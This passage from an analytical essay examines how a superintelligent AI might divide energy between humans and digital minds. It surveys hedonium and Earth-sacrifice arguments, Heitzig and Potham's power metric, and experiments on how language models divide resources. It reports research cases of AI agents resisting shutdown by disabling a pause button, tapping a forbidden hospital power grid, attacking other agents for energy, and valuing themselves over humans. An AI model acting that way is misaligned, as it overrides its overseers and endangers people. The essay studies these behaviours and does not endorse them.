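However, the first civilisation can postpone its spending on welfare. It can send out self-copying probes that travel as fast as possible and start creating good lives only when there is little left to claim. Each probe already has to carry an AI, star maps and a large store of technical knowledge. Instructions for what to do after settlement might add a billionth to the stored data and slow the probe by a trillionth. After 10 billion light-years, it would be a hundredth of a light-year behind a probe without the instructions, which is less than the random variation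 from collisions or the spacing of stars. Because the probes can reach only a finite region, the delay never has time to become significant. Error-correcting codes could keep the instructions intact over many generations of copies.

The argument assumes that settlers are patient enough to delay their reward and don't have to spend most of what they gain on defence. It also doesn't support the case for people on Earth, who can't postpone their welfare until the frontier closes. Still, competition gives the AI little reason to take their sunlight, because launching 0.14 seconds late leaves its spacecraft about 43,000 kilometres behind, a trivial distance compared with the gaps between stars.

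### Reserving the Milky Way

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers an AI that tries to do whatever is objectively right and discovers that this means producing the most pleasure. *Superintelligence odds and ends II* quotes his account of what might follow, in which the AI converts the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to generate as much pleasure as possible. Everyone probably dies, because simulating existing human brains isn't the most efficient way to produce pleasure.

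Bostrom's alternative is to set aside a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, and convert everything else. People and animals could flourish in the preserve for billions of years. Ord counts 20 billion reachable galaxies, so the AI would lose about as much by giving up one as by delaying its expansion four months. Shulman and Bostrom's 0.01% reserve would be two million galaxies.

Bostrom admits that someone who prefers the preserve doesn't put acting permissibly above everything else, but he thinks such a person can still give morality great weight. *Superintelligence odds and ends II* expresses the same preference but rejects this defence. It argues that only the Milky Way should count in the comparison, because the rest of the universe is the same under both plans. The galaxy might hold $10^{24}$ thriving beings as a preserve, or $10^{45}$ even happier ones as hedonium. It likens Bostrom's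 appeal to fractions to excusing a murder because more than seven billion people are still alive.

This objection is strong if every unit of pleasure counts the same however much exists elsewhere. A defender of the preserve then has to argue that people may keep something even when others would benefit more from it. If additional pleasure matters less in a universe already full of it, what happens in the other galaxies is relevant.

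HedWeb suggests a similar compromise between different kinds of utilitarian, under which they might keep the whole Local Supercluster for beings like us and put hedonium beyond it. A sphere with a radius of 300 million light-years, which Ord describes as about the size of our supercluster, contains roughly six millionths of the reachable volume. Sparing it would give up as much as delaying expansion by about 30,000 years. It would also rule out converting the region that Bostrom used for his estimate of $10^{29}$ lives per second.

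In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Bostrom gives a more speculative reason for restraint. He thinks far more powerful beings probably exist somewhere and may share norms that we have reason to respect. Such norms might let a civilisation keep some of its resources for its own purposes, and a hard maximising attitude might itself be wrong. But he also thinks an exclusive focus on human welfare may be objectionable and, if so, people wouldn't be entitled to decide how much to keep for themselves.

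None of these reserves helps people unless it applies from the start. The AI has to launch its spacecraft from inside the Milky Way. If it first uses all of the Sun's output for ten years, no people will survive to use the galaxy it leaves for them.

### Does the sacrifice ever end?

One objection to sacrificing Earth for a larger future is that the same reasoning would require the AI to sacrifice that future for a still larger one, and so on. An AI that always gave up the present would never reach any of the futures it was saving for.

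The usual reply is that the reachable universe and the time before its usable energy runs out are both finite, so there must be a last and largest future. The sacrifices may also be separated by long periods in which people enjoy what earlier sacrifices produced. Ord's figures support the first part of this reply. Settlers travelling at a constant fraction of the speed of light could reach 99% of the galaxies available to them within 100 billion years. After about 150 billion years, our group of galaxies will be cut off from all the others, and no further expansion will be possible.

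The wait could still be extremely long. Ord expects that most computation, and most lives, could come after that isolation begins. An AI that maximised the total might keep every earlier generation short of resources to save energy for that period. The reply shows that somebody eventually benefits, but it gives the earlier generations no reason to accept having less. It also relies on the expansion of space continuing to accelerate. Ord warns that some evidence casts doubt on this, and that if the standard model is wrong, the limits he calculates may not exist.

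### Duties to people who already exist

Many people would say that the AI must not kill eight billion people, whatever it could build with their resources. On this view, sparing Earth is a limit on what the AI may do, so the AI doesn't have to weigh it against the lives lost by delaying expansion into space. People also have a stronger prior claim to their sunlight than to a distant galaxy.

A defender of sacrifice can answer that today's population is an arbitrary generation, the one alive when superintelligence arrived. To the beings who could have existed, giving up so many lives for that generation might seem far more abhorrent. Some people also think that duties not to harm give way when enough is at stake. At $10^{29}$ lives per second, the stakes would pass almost any threshold within moments, so a duty that protects Earth has to hold however many lives are at stake.

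Leaving Earth its sunlight means giving up about one part in a billion billion of the reachable universe. Designers could therefore make this an absolute duty without noticeably reducing what the AI could achieve. In other situations, an absolute duty could require the AI to give up a great deal.

### Whether possible people have claims

The defender's answer assumes that beings who never exist can have a complaint. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom also considers a "person-affecting" utilitarianism, on which we have obligations mainly to people who exist now or will exist. He says that on this view, effects on who will exist give us no general reason to act. Changing when settlement begins would change which people are born. A second's delay would therefore wrong nobody, but stripping Earth would kill the people whose interests count.

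A person-affecting AI could still have reason to invest in space. Bostrom thinks there may be at least a 1% chance that some people now alive will survive long enough to benefit from settling it. If they could use the extra resources to live for billions of subjective years, and the value of each year didn't fall sharply, even a small chance of this would be extremely valuable to them. The AI could then ask people to accept a few years with fewer resources in return for a chance at much longer lives, but it would have to keep them alive in the meantime.

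Concern for existing people can also favour haste because they are ageing. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He finds that, from a person-affecting standpoint, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Bostrom is arguing for taking risks on people's behalf, whereas in the sacrifice dilemma the AI harms them to benefit others.

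Doubt about whether possible people matter does little to protect Earth if the AI simply multiplies probabilities by lives. Suppose it thinks there is a 1% chance that possible people count as much as existing ones. The expected loss from the 0.14-second delay is then about $10^{26}$ lives, still far more than the eight billion people on Earth. The AI would leave Earth its sunlight only if it put the probability below about 6 in $10^{19}$.

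In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter suggests treating the person-affecting view as a "caucus" in a moral parliament, where different moral theories have seats. If the theories bargained, those that value possible lives could give up Earth's sunlight in return for almost everything else in reach. This would protect people only if a theory's number of seats did not depend on how many lives it counted.

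## An AI that maximises human power instead of human utility

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose an AI that tries to increase people's power, meaning their ability to reach a wide range of goals. It doesn't try to learn which goals people have, because those change and nobody can identify them reliably. In most cases, such an AI would divide a resource equally between two people. By contrast, an AI that maximises the number of lives favours whoever can create the most lives, and one that maximises satisfaction favours whoever is easiest to satisfy.

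### Counting the goals people can reach

A goal is any set of states of the world that someone might want, such as all those in which she lives by the sea. For each person $h$ and goal $g$, the AI estimates $V_h(g)$, the probability that she would reach the goal if she had it. The estimate allows for her mistakes and habits, other people's behaviour and the AI's own plans. The AI then calculates

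$$X_h = \sum_g V_h(g)^{\zeta}, \qquad W_h = \log_2 X_h$$

$X_h$ is roughly the number of goals that person $h$ can achieve, and $W_h$ is her power in bits. Someone who can choose freely among eight goals has 3 bits, and each doubling of the number of goals adds one more. The parameter $\zeta$ gives more weight to goals she can achieve reliably. At the paper's preferred value of 2, two certain goals count as 2, but four goals with a 50% chance each count as only 1 in total.

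The score for everyone at a given moment is

$$U = -\Big(\sum_h X_h^{-\xi}\Big)^{\eta}$$

Each person adds a penalty to the sum, $X_h^{-\xi}$, which shrinks as she gains power. The parameter $\xi$ sets the aversion to inequality, because a higher value makes the penalties of the least powerful dominate the sum. At any one moment, the sum ranks outcomes exactly as α-fairness applied to the number of goals would, with $\alpha = 1 + \xi$.

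Heitzig and Potham choose $\xi = 1$ so that the AI won't take away one person's last choice to help another. If the first person drops from two goals to one, her penalty rises by 0.5. Another person who already has at least two goals has a penalty of at most 0.5, so no gain to him can make up for her loss. Gains to two other people can, because if each of them goes from two goals to five, the total penalty for all three people falls from 1.5 to 1.4. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, prove that one person's last choice is protected against gains to $k$ others who start with two goals each if $k \leq 2^{\xi} - 1$. Protecting one person against eight billion others would take a $\xi$ of about 33.

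To compare whole futures, the AI adds up the expected scores over time, with a discount $\gamma_r$:

$$V_r = \mathbb{E}\sum_{t} \gamma_r^{\,t}\, U(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$. Setting $\eta$ above 1 makes bad moments count more than proportionally, so the AI prefers steady power to a shortage followed by plenty. The paper's experiment used $\eta = 1.1$. If everyone is identical and the number of goals they can reach rises in proportion to what they consume, these settings correspond to a curvature of $1 + \xi\eta = 2.1$ in the growth model. With the other numbers from that example unchanged, the AI would leave people about 48% of output.

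The maximisation is "soft", meaning the AI takes better actions more often but doesn't always take the best one. Heitzig and Potham prefer this to full maximisation, which could destroy some aspect of power that their metric misses.

### Dividing a resource between two people

Suppose the AI has $M$ units of a resource, and $m$ units give a person $f(m)$ bits of power. If one person gets $m$ and the other gets the rest, the score is

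$$U(m) = -\Big(2^{-\xi f(m)} + 2^{-\xi f(M-m)}\Big)^{\eta}$$

If $f$ is concave or linear, each person's penalty $2^{-\xi f}$ falls steeply at first and then flattens out, so moving a unit from the person with more to the person with less removes more penalty than it adds, until both have $M/2$. Because power is a logarithm, measured in bits, the AI divides the resource equally even when every extra unit multiplies the number of reachable goals by the same factor, which is the linear case.

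One of the paper's models shows where $f$ might come from. The world has a number of yes-or-no features, and whoever controls each feature tosses a coin unless someone pays one unit for a particular result. With four features, a person has 15 possible goals: four that involve one feature, six that involve two, four that involve three, and one that involves all four. If she has one unit, she is certain to reach any one-feature goal and has a 50% chance of reaching a two-feature goal. With $\zeta = 2$, her total is

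$$X(1) = 4 + \frac{6}{4} + \frac{4}{16} + \frac{1}{64} \approx 5.8$$

| Units | Goals within reach, X | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 11.1 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 14.3 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 15.0 | 3.9 |

If the AI divides four units between two such people, with $\xi = 1$, the total penalty is 0.18 for an equal split, 0.24 for a split of three and one, and 0.76 if one person gets everything. Heitzig and Potham show that the equal split remains optimal in this model even if goals that involve more features get less weight, or exponentially more.

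The result changes if each addition to someone's resources increases their power more than the last, as it might with a machine that does almost nothing until it has enough electricity. If $f(m) = m^2$ and there is one unit to divide, the total penalty is 1.68 for an equal split and 1.5 if one person gets everything, so the AI gives one person the whole unit. The metric doesn't determine which person. Raising $\xi$ to 4 restores the equal split. With $f(m) = m^2 + 0.1\log m$, where having almost nothing is very bad, the AI gives one person about 14% and the other 86%.

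### How much the AI may use for computing

Heitzig and Potham divide resources only between people, but their formula can be extended to the AI's own computation. Because the formula sums over humans only, the AI should use energy for computation only if this increases what people can do.

Suppose the AI takes $c$ of 100 units for computing and divides the rest equally between two people. Each can reach as many goals as she has units of energy, multiplied by $1 + c/20$ because computing helps her use the energy better. These numbers are invented. The AI maximises

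$$\frac{100-c}{2}\left(1 + \frac{c}{20}\right)$$

which peaks at $c = 40$. Each person then gets 30 units and can reach 90 goals, compared with 50 if the AI took nothing. If computing were only a fifth as useful, so that the multiplier was $1 + c/100$, the best amount would be zero. The value of $\xi$ doesn't matter here because both people gain equally. It would matter if computing helped one of them and left the other without electricity.

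The AI couldn't raise its score by running more digital minds, even if they counted as human, because every additional person adds a penalty, however powerful she is. The same penalty gives the AI a reason to discourage human births. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that population ethics, and the question of who counts as human, could cause problems on a large scale.

The AI might still end up holding most of the resources. In one example, a robot opens boxes of switches that control different aspects of the world, and people can read the labels on fewer than half of them. The robot hands over the readable switches and keeps the others, because handing them over would delay the next box without helping anyone. An AI could keep distant stars for the same reason, since the score counts people's lack of power but not how much power the AI has.

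### Resources people control and services the AI provides

An AI can increase someone's power by giving her energy or by doing things for her. Suppose it can perform task A or task B. If it performs A, she can reach one goal, so $X = 1$. If it promises to do whichever she asks for, and she never makes a mistake, $X = 2$. If it gives her two unlabelled buttons, she has to guess, and $X$ falls to 0.5. Heating on a fixed schedule therefore adds less power than heating she can adjust. Energy that she can also sell or use for welding adds even more, unless the AI would do all of these things on request.

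More options don't always help, because people make mistakes when they choose from a long list. If someone picks the wrong one of two options about 5% of the time, the paper's formula puts the ideal number of options at about 18.

Services also stop if the AI breaks down. Suppose someone who relies on services can reach 16 goals while the AI works but only one if it fails. If she owned the equipment, she could always reach eight. With the paper's settings, services score higher only if the risk of failure is below about 6%. Heitzig and Potham suggest building the AI to assume that it may fail, so that it avoids making people too dependent on it.

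Dependence also affects whether people can switch the AI off. In another of the paper's examples, the AI usually leaves its pause button working but disables a button that would destroy it, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. If it considers its help valuable enough, it may disable the pause button too. So an AI that provides irreplaceable services has more reason to resist a pause than one that has given people their own equipment.

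Current AI systems raise milder versions of this concern. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) argue in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* that existing training methods often encourage assistants to complete tasks on their own when they should leave important decisions to the user. *Who's in Charge?* examines 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for the risk that users form a distorted picture of reality or act against their own values. Severe risk appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though the rate was much higher in areas such as relationships. A misled user may have as many options as before, so counting the goals she can reach could miss the harm.

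### Tests in small grid worlds

The 2025 paper includes one experiment, in which a simulated robot and human share a small grid. A locked door, which only the robot can open, separates the human from a green square that she wants to reach. The robot doesn't know which square she wants to reach, so it treats every open cell as a possible goal. It first learned a model of how the human moves towards different goals, and then learned by trial and error which of its actions increased her power. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

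This shows that an AI using the metric can help a person usefully without knowing their goal. But the grid has only one human, so this doesn't test the aversion to inequality or the division of resources, which only the mathematics supports.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, show why it matters how an AI combines different people's power. They trained assistants to maximise one user's power on a grid shared with a bystander, using an older measure of power based on how much a person's actions influence what happens next. Compared with an assistant that acted at random, these assistants reduced the bystander's power in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what they were able to do. Some stayed on the bystander's goal, and others left her trapped in a corner because freeing her did not increase the user's power.

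Yang and colleagues then had the assistant maximise the sum of both people's power. Of 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, the new objective increased her power in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals. The researchers gave both people equal weight but note that there is "no ground truth" about whom to prioritise. Heitzig and Potham's formula would favour whoever had less power, but the researchers did not test it.

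### Comparing people by their goals

Heitzig and Potham argue in the 2026 paper that their metric avoids the usual problems of adding up utilities. The chance of reaching a goal always lies between 0 and 1, so nobody can dominate the total by having very strong feelings, and a super-beneficiary would get no extra energy just for enjoying energy more.

The AI still has to compare people, because it counts their goals. Suppose two people can each reach goals in proportion to the energy they receive, and the AI gives them 50 units each. Someone then splits each goal on the first person's list into four versions, such as living by the sea in a red, blue, green or white house. Her life hasn't changed, but her $X$ is four times as large for the same energy. With $\xi = 1$, the AI now gives her 33.3 units and the other person 66.7. Multiplying someone's utility function by four can distort a division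 in much the same way.

Heitzig and Potham recognise that the choice of goals can distort the metric or let someone manipulate it. As an alternative, they suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal. This would give everyone the same list of goals, but the count would depend on how finely the AI's model divides up the world. A model that distinguished a thousand states of one person's workshop and ten of another's farm would make the first person look more powerful.

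Counting all goals equally is also a judgement about what matters. Suppose the AI wants a woman's farm for a data centre and offers her a city flat in exchange. She can reach 20 goals on the farm and could reach 200 others in the city. By this metric, the move is a large gain, even if staying on the farm is the only goal she cares about. Keeping the farm would score higher only if that goal counted for more than 181 ordinary ones. Somebody would have to decide whether it did, and whether her attachment should count for more than her neighbour's, which would bring back the need to compare how strongly people feel.

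### Unused power and harmful power

The farm example also illustrates a more general objection, that power is worth little to someone who never uses it. Heitzig and Potham reply that people's goals change and that an AI acting on its guesses about those goals can go badly wrong. Their working hypothesis is that an AI can be useful without knowing anyone's actual goals. In the 2026 paper, they also suggest a compromise in which the AI gradually learns which goals are likely and gives those more weight. This AI would waste fewer resources on options nobody wants, but it would again depend on a model of what people want.

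People can also use power to harm themselves. In the 2025 paper's example, a person who can reach 100 goals might want a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the pill adds slightly to her options, but taking it would remove nearly all of them. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the AI provides the pill only if the chance that she takes it is below about one in a million at each step. Under the same formula, the AI would withhold even a much more useful tool, one that doubled her reachable goals to 200 but could cause an equally permanent disaster, unless the risk was below about one in 20,000 per step.

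Heitzig and Potham expect the AI to be even more reluctant to provide the means to harm others, because it is averse to inequality, but they haven't proved this. Their expectation seems plausible for weapons, since victims who are killed or disabled lose most of their power. But cruelty that leaves the victim's options intact would not lower the AI's score, however much the victim suffered.

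## How people and language models divide resources in experiments

Heitzig and Potham's experiment had only one human, so it couldn't show whether people would find the AI's divisions fair. Other researchers have asked people to judge divisions directly, and have put the same questions to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People tend to prefer more equal divisions than the one that maximizes the utilitarian sum. The models' answers vary between models and often change with the wording of the question.

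### Three proposals for a health department

Moore and colleagues asked adults in the United States to imagine that their local health department wanted feedback on three proposals. Each proposal would benefit three equally large groups, for example through shorter waits, cheaper visits or longer lives. Participants chose the proposal they considered the "best compromise". In one scenario, the proposals cut the average cost of a medical visit by these amounts, in dollars:

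| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The utilitarian sum favors proposal two. The Nash rule, which multiplies the groups' gains, favors proposal three.

The researchers generated 19,657 scenarios from the amounts 1, 51 and 101, and the two rules gave different results in 162 of them. They tested 102 people in each of four conditions. One condition showed only the numbers. The others added a chart on which the proposal with the largest sum covered the most area, a chart on which the proposal with the largest product filled the most volume, or both charts.

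Each condition produced 216 answers to scenarios where the rules disagreed. When participants saw only numbers, 54% of answers matched the Nash rule and 17% matched the sum rule. With charts, 67% to 76% matched the Nash rule and 11% to 18% matched the sum rule. The 76% came from participants who saw only the area chart, which made the sum rule's proposal look biggest. In every condition, people chose the sum rule's proposal less often than the one-third expected from random guessing.

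Many participants seem to have struggled without a chart. In scenarios where both rules favored the same proposal, only 42% of answers matched it when people saw just the numbers, compared with 64% to 76% when they had charts.

These results count against the sum, but they don't single out the Nash rule. With the amounts 1, 51 and 101, a proposal's product is at most 10,201 if any group gets 1, and at least 132,651 if every group gets 51 or more. The Nash rule's choice therefore always had the highest minimum on offer, or tied for it, so it was also consistent with maximin. Moore and colleagues compared those two rules separately and report a strong preference for the Nash rule. The Nash rule also beat a rule that subtracts a penalty for inequality from the sum, at every size of penalty where the two rules disagreed.

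A participant could choose proposal three and still accept the utilitarian sum. She might think that the first $51 off a medical bill helps a patient more than the next $50. If the benefit is the square root of the saving, the three proposals have total benefits of 9.1, 21.1 and 21.4, so proposal three has the largest sum. The study counted each dollar, day or year as one unit of utility, so it can't distinguish a preference for the Nash rule from a belief in diminishing returns. An AI that divides energy needs to know which view people hold, because diminishing returns for people don't protect them under a utilitarian sum if digital minds' returns stay constant.

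The scenarios also leave out much of what makes dividing resources with digital minds difficult. All three groups' gains were measured in the same units, so it made no difference that the Nash rule doesn't depend on the scale of each party's utility. No group could keep any of the benefits if the others refused to agree, whereas an AI that controls all the resources could.

Other experiments give more support to choosing the largest total. Moore and colleagues cite one by Bruner in which participants preferred the division with the largest total to the one that was best for the worst-off (maximin). People who reject the largest total when the alternative is a moderate compromise may still prefer it to maximin.

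The researchers gave the same scenarios to language models, replacing the charts with written descriptions of each rule's steps. When the rules disagreed, a June 2023 version of GPT-4 chose the Nash proposal even more often than people did. But when both rules favored the same proposal, it often chose another. In scenarios built from the amounts 1, 51 and 101, it chose the proposal both rules favored more often than chance only when the prompt described the Nash calculation. With amounts drawn at random from 1 to 101, it did better than chance in every condition. Claude 3, from 2024, performed similarly, and smaller models did worse. A model that misses a proposal both rules favor probably isn't applying either rule reliably.

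Moore and colleagues also checked how often the choice of rule changes the answer in existing datasets. It did in about 15% of cases in Value Kaleidoscope, a collection of moral dilemmas with weighted values for and against, but in about 1% or less in two others. Those cases have a few fixed options, but an AI that can divide energy into any amounts will usually get a different split from each rule.

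### Dividing goods and money

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) uses ten problems that people had already answered for a study published in 2007. Each problem lists several indivisible goods and how much each person values them. The following one also includes five units of money to hand out.

| | First good | Second good | Third good |
|---|---|---|---|
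| Ana | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Ben | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Cara | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If Ana gets the first good, Ben the second good and the money, and Cara the third good, everyone ends up with 45. This division was the choice of 55.1% of the human participants. Among the four models tested, all from 2024, GPT-4o proposed it in 8% of its answers, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B in none. The equal division adds up to 135. The largest possible total is 140, but it requires giving Cara both the first and third goods, which leaves Ana with at most the five units of money.

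Hosseini and Khanna asked each model 100 times for the fairest division in each problem, and checked the answers against several criteria. A division is equitable if it makes the gap between the best-off and worst-off person as small as possible. It is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share. The table shows how often the answers met each of four criteria across all ten problems. One division can meet several criteria.

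| | Equitable | Envy-free | Maximin | Largest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30.7% | 43.8% | 34.4% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 40.9% | 33.3% | 24.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.7% | 51.1% | 24.1% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.9% | 38.6% | 14.4% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.5% | 25.8% | 13.6% | 36.2% |

People chose equitable divisions about four times as often as the models did. They chose envy-free divisions even more often, but these were easier to find. One problem, for example, had 28 envy-free divisions and only one perfectly equal division.

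The models may have missed the equal divisions because they couldn't find them. Their explanations often described giving each item in turn to whoever valued it most, a procedure that rarely produces equality. They also made mistakes when comparing values. When Hosseini and Khanna instead gave the models four or five divisions to choose from, GPT-4o chose the perfectly equal one more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it more than 70% of the time in four of the five. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B still almost never did. An AI might therefore be able to recognise a fair division of energy on a list but fail to produce one itself, and multiple-choice tests wouldn't reveal the problem.

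Instructions didn't reliably make the models divide resources equitably. When the researchers told the models that they cared about minimising inequality, GPT-4o gave an equitable division about 17% of the time, and the other models did so much less often.

The researchers also made the model one of the recipients. In the 2007 study, people's answers didn't change significantly when they had a stake in the result. All four models' answers did change, sometimes favoring the model and sometimes giving up its share to benefit someone else, depending on the problem and the role. But the model was playing a person who wanted goods, so the results don't show how it would treat a claim to its own electricity or hardware.

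### Exchange rates between AI and human well-being

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure directly how much models value AIs and people. They described two states of the world and asked the model which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. After many such questions, with the options in both orders, they gave each outcome an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ that best explained how often the model chose it:

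$$p_{xy} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{s}\right), \qquad s^2 = \sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2$$

Here $p_{xy}$ is the probability that the model prefers $x$ to $y$, and $\Phi$ converts the gap in utility into a probability using the bell curve. To compare amounts, such as ten years of healthy life for one person and five for another, they fitted a logarithmic curve for each recipient $X$:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

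They then calculated how much of one good had the same utility as a given amount of another. For GPT-4o, roughly ten lives in the United States were worth one in Japan. The model also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of other AIs above that of some people.

Small changes in the underlying answers can change these ratios a lot. If two curves have the same slope $a$, one unit of the first good is worth $e^{(b_1-b_2)/a}$ units of the second. Halving the gap between $b_1$ and $b_2$ reduces a ratio of 10 to 1 to about 3.2 to 1.

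Changing only the wording can have an effect this large. One critic reran the comparison of nationalities with the released code and got an exchange rate of 6.2 American lives to one Japanese life. When he changed the question to state that the people in the option not chosen would die, the ratio fell to 1.7. The original wording can sound like a choice between two pieces of good news, because hearing that one person recovered from an illness doesn't imply that another died.

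An AI that used such ratios to divide energy would give people very different amounts under the two wordings. In the example with 100 units and a utilitarian sum, people get 25 units if their utility and computation's count equally, 8.7 if computation's counts 1.7 times as much, and 0.65 if it counts 6.2 times as much.

The finding that GPT-4o is selfish has a further problem, because the question called the model "you". In a smaller test on GPT-4o-mini, the same critic found that the model valued years of life for "you" far more than years for "You (an AI assistant based on the GPT-4 architecture)". It valued years for an AI assistant described in the third person least of all. If the model answered the first version as a person would, which is possible, its high value for "you" doesn't mean it values AIs more than people.

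One of the paper's authors replied that the original question deliberately asked about states of the world and that the new wording describes different states. He agreed that the models have no single utility function, and said that letting them reason before answering brought the ratios much closer to 1.

The preferences do seem consistent when the wording stays the same. In the version Mazeika and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, the fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's choices on pairs left out of the fitting, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. That version moves the exchange rates to an appendix. Its main text cites favoring AIs over animals as an example of a bias, although its abstract still says some AIs value themselves over humans.

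Later in 2025, another writer used a similar method on newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but compared only groups of people. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" highest among several groups of immigrants and "illegal aliens" second lowest, although both labels describe the same people. The model was evidently responding to the label, and "AI", "digital mind" and "computer program" might produce answers that differ as much.

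*Utility Engineering* also describes a way to change a model's preferences. The researchers used language models to simulate a citizens' assembly, with profiles based on US census data, and trained Llama 3.1 8B to give the assembly's answers. Its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, though real citizens might have chosen differently from the simulated ones. Designers could use the same method to raise or lower the value a model puts on AIs, so a measured exchange rate may reflect a model's training more than what AIs in general will want.

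### Power from a hospital grid

Mazeika and colleagues asked models what they preferred, while Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, had models act in a simulation where AI agents could take energy from people. Four copies of the same model try to survive for 13 turns, and each loses one unit of power per turn. They can draw on a shared battery, give one another power, or take ten units at a time from a grid. The models are told that the grid powers hospitals and homes and that using it is forbidden.

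The researchers ran 11 models from 2024 and 2025 through 570 simulations. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B almost never tapped the grid, even when they were about to run out of power. Gemini 2.0 Flash, o4-mini and Qwen 2.5 72B often did. Nearly half of the models tapped it substantially more when power was scarce.

In two of the three versions of the simulation, some agents tapped the grid even though they began with enough power to last the whole game. The most taps in one simulation was 36, which would supply 360 units. Four agents need only 52 units to survive all 13 turns.

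The agents almost never shared power with one another. Those that left the grid alone survived only half the time, although all could have survived by cooperating. Mohammadi and Yavari then began adding text to an agent's instructions that described simulated guilt after it tapped the grid and satisfaction after it helped another agent. This cut tapping by up to 54%.

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) also found large differences between models, in a test where two AI agents were running out of energy and one could attack the other to take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the instructions called the situation a game. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of the trials either way, and GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. All the percentages are multiples of a sixth, which suggests as few as six trials per condition,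 so the exact rates are unreliable. The results also may not show how the models would treat people, because the victim was another AI.

*Survival Games* (2025) made a robot controlled by a language model compete for food with two simulated humans, and told the robot either to keep everyone alive or to put its own survival first. The humans followed fixed rules. There were only three runs for each combination of model and instruction, so the study could detect only large differences in behaviour.

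These simulations are closer to the real problem than multiple-choice questions are, but the models only produced text about imaginary power and food. A model that recognises a test might behave better because it is being tested, or worse because nobody will get hurt. An AI in control of a real grid would have much more information, more time to reason and probably different training. The resource simulations used models from 2025 or earlier, so their results may not apply to current systems, though the inconsistency may be harder to remove through training. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) concludes that nobody can assume models will handle conflicts between rights in the same way across languages, question formats and wordings.

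### Is public acceptance a reason to adopt a rule?

If most people prefer the Nash rule's compromises, designers might take that as a reason to build the rule into an AI. One argument is that people's judgements are evidence about what is fair. Philosophers have long treated their own reactions to particular cases as such evidence, as Harsanyi did with the two pneumonia patients. Moore and colleagues used many more cases and judges. If Harsanyi's reaction counts against maximin, the reactions of several hundred people to proposal two should count against the sum.

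But many people can share a mistake about fairness, as most members of some societies did when they accepted slavery. Participants also judged particular proposals, not the rules behind them. Someone who chose proposal three might reject the Nash rule after learning that it can give digital minds half of the energy, or reject maximin for giving them almost none.

People's acceptance of a rule can also matter even if it isn't evidence that the rule is fair. They have to live with the division, and an AI that imposed a rule they rejected would be taking a decision away from them. They would also be more likely to resist that rule. Hibbard gave a similar reason for avoiding the minimum rule, which he doubted the public would support. A survey about medical bills isn't enough to show this kind of acceptance. That would take something closer to real consent, such as a vote by people who have seen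 what each rule would mean for their own energy supply.

How much weight people's consent should carry depends on what the computing is for. If an AI uses hardware only to serve people, they are the only claimants, and their agreement to a rule is a strong reason to follow it. If the hardware runs minds with interests of their own, a human vote represents only one side of the division, and one party's approval doesn't make a contract fair. The digital minds might not exist yet when people vote.

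Surveys are also a poor guide to dividing very large stocks. The health scenarios used amounts from 1 to 101, but the rules' divisions differ much more when an AI has 10,000 units to share than when it has 100. Researchers could ask about the larger stock, though few people have experience judging such a choice.

Even a well-informed vote needs a method of counting. Suppose 60 people slightly prefer the Nash rule and 40 prefer the sum twice as strongly. The Nash rule wins a majority vote, but the sum wins 80 to 60 if the designers add up the strength of people's preferences. The designers would therefore have to choose a way of combining preferences before they could ask people which way to use.
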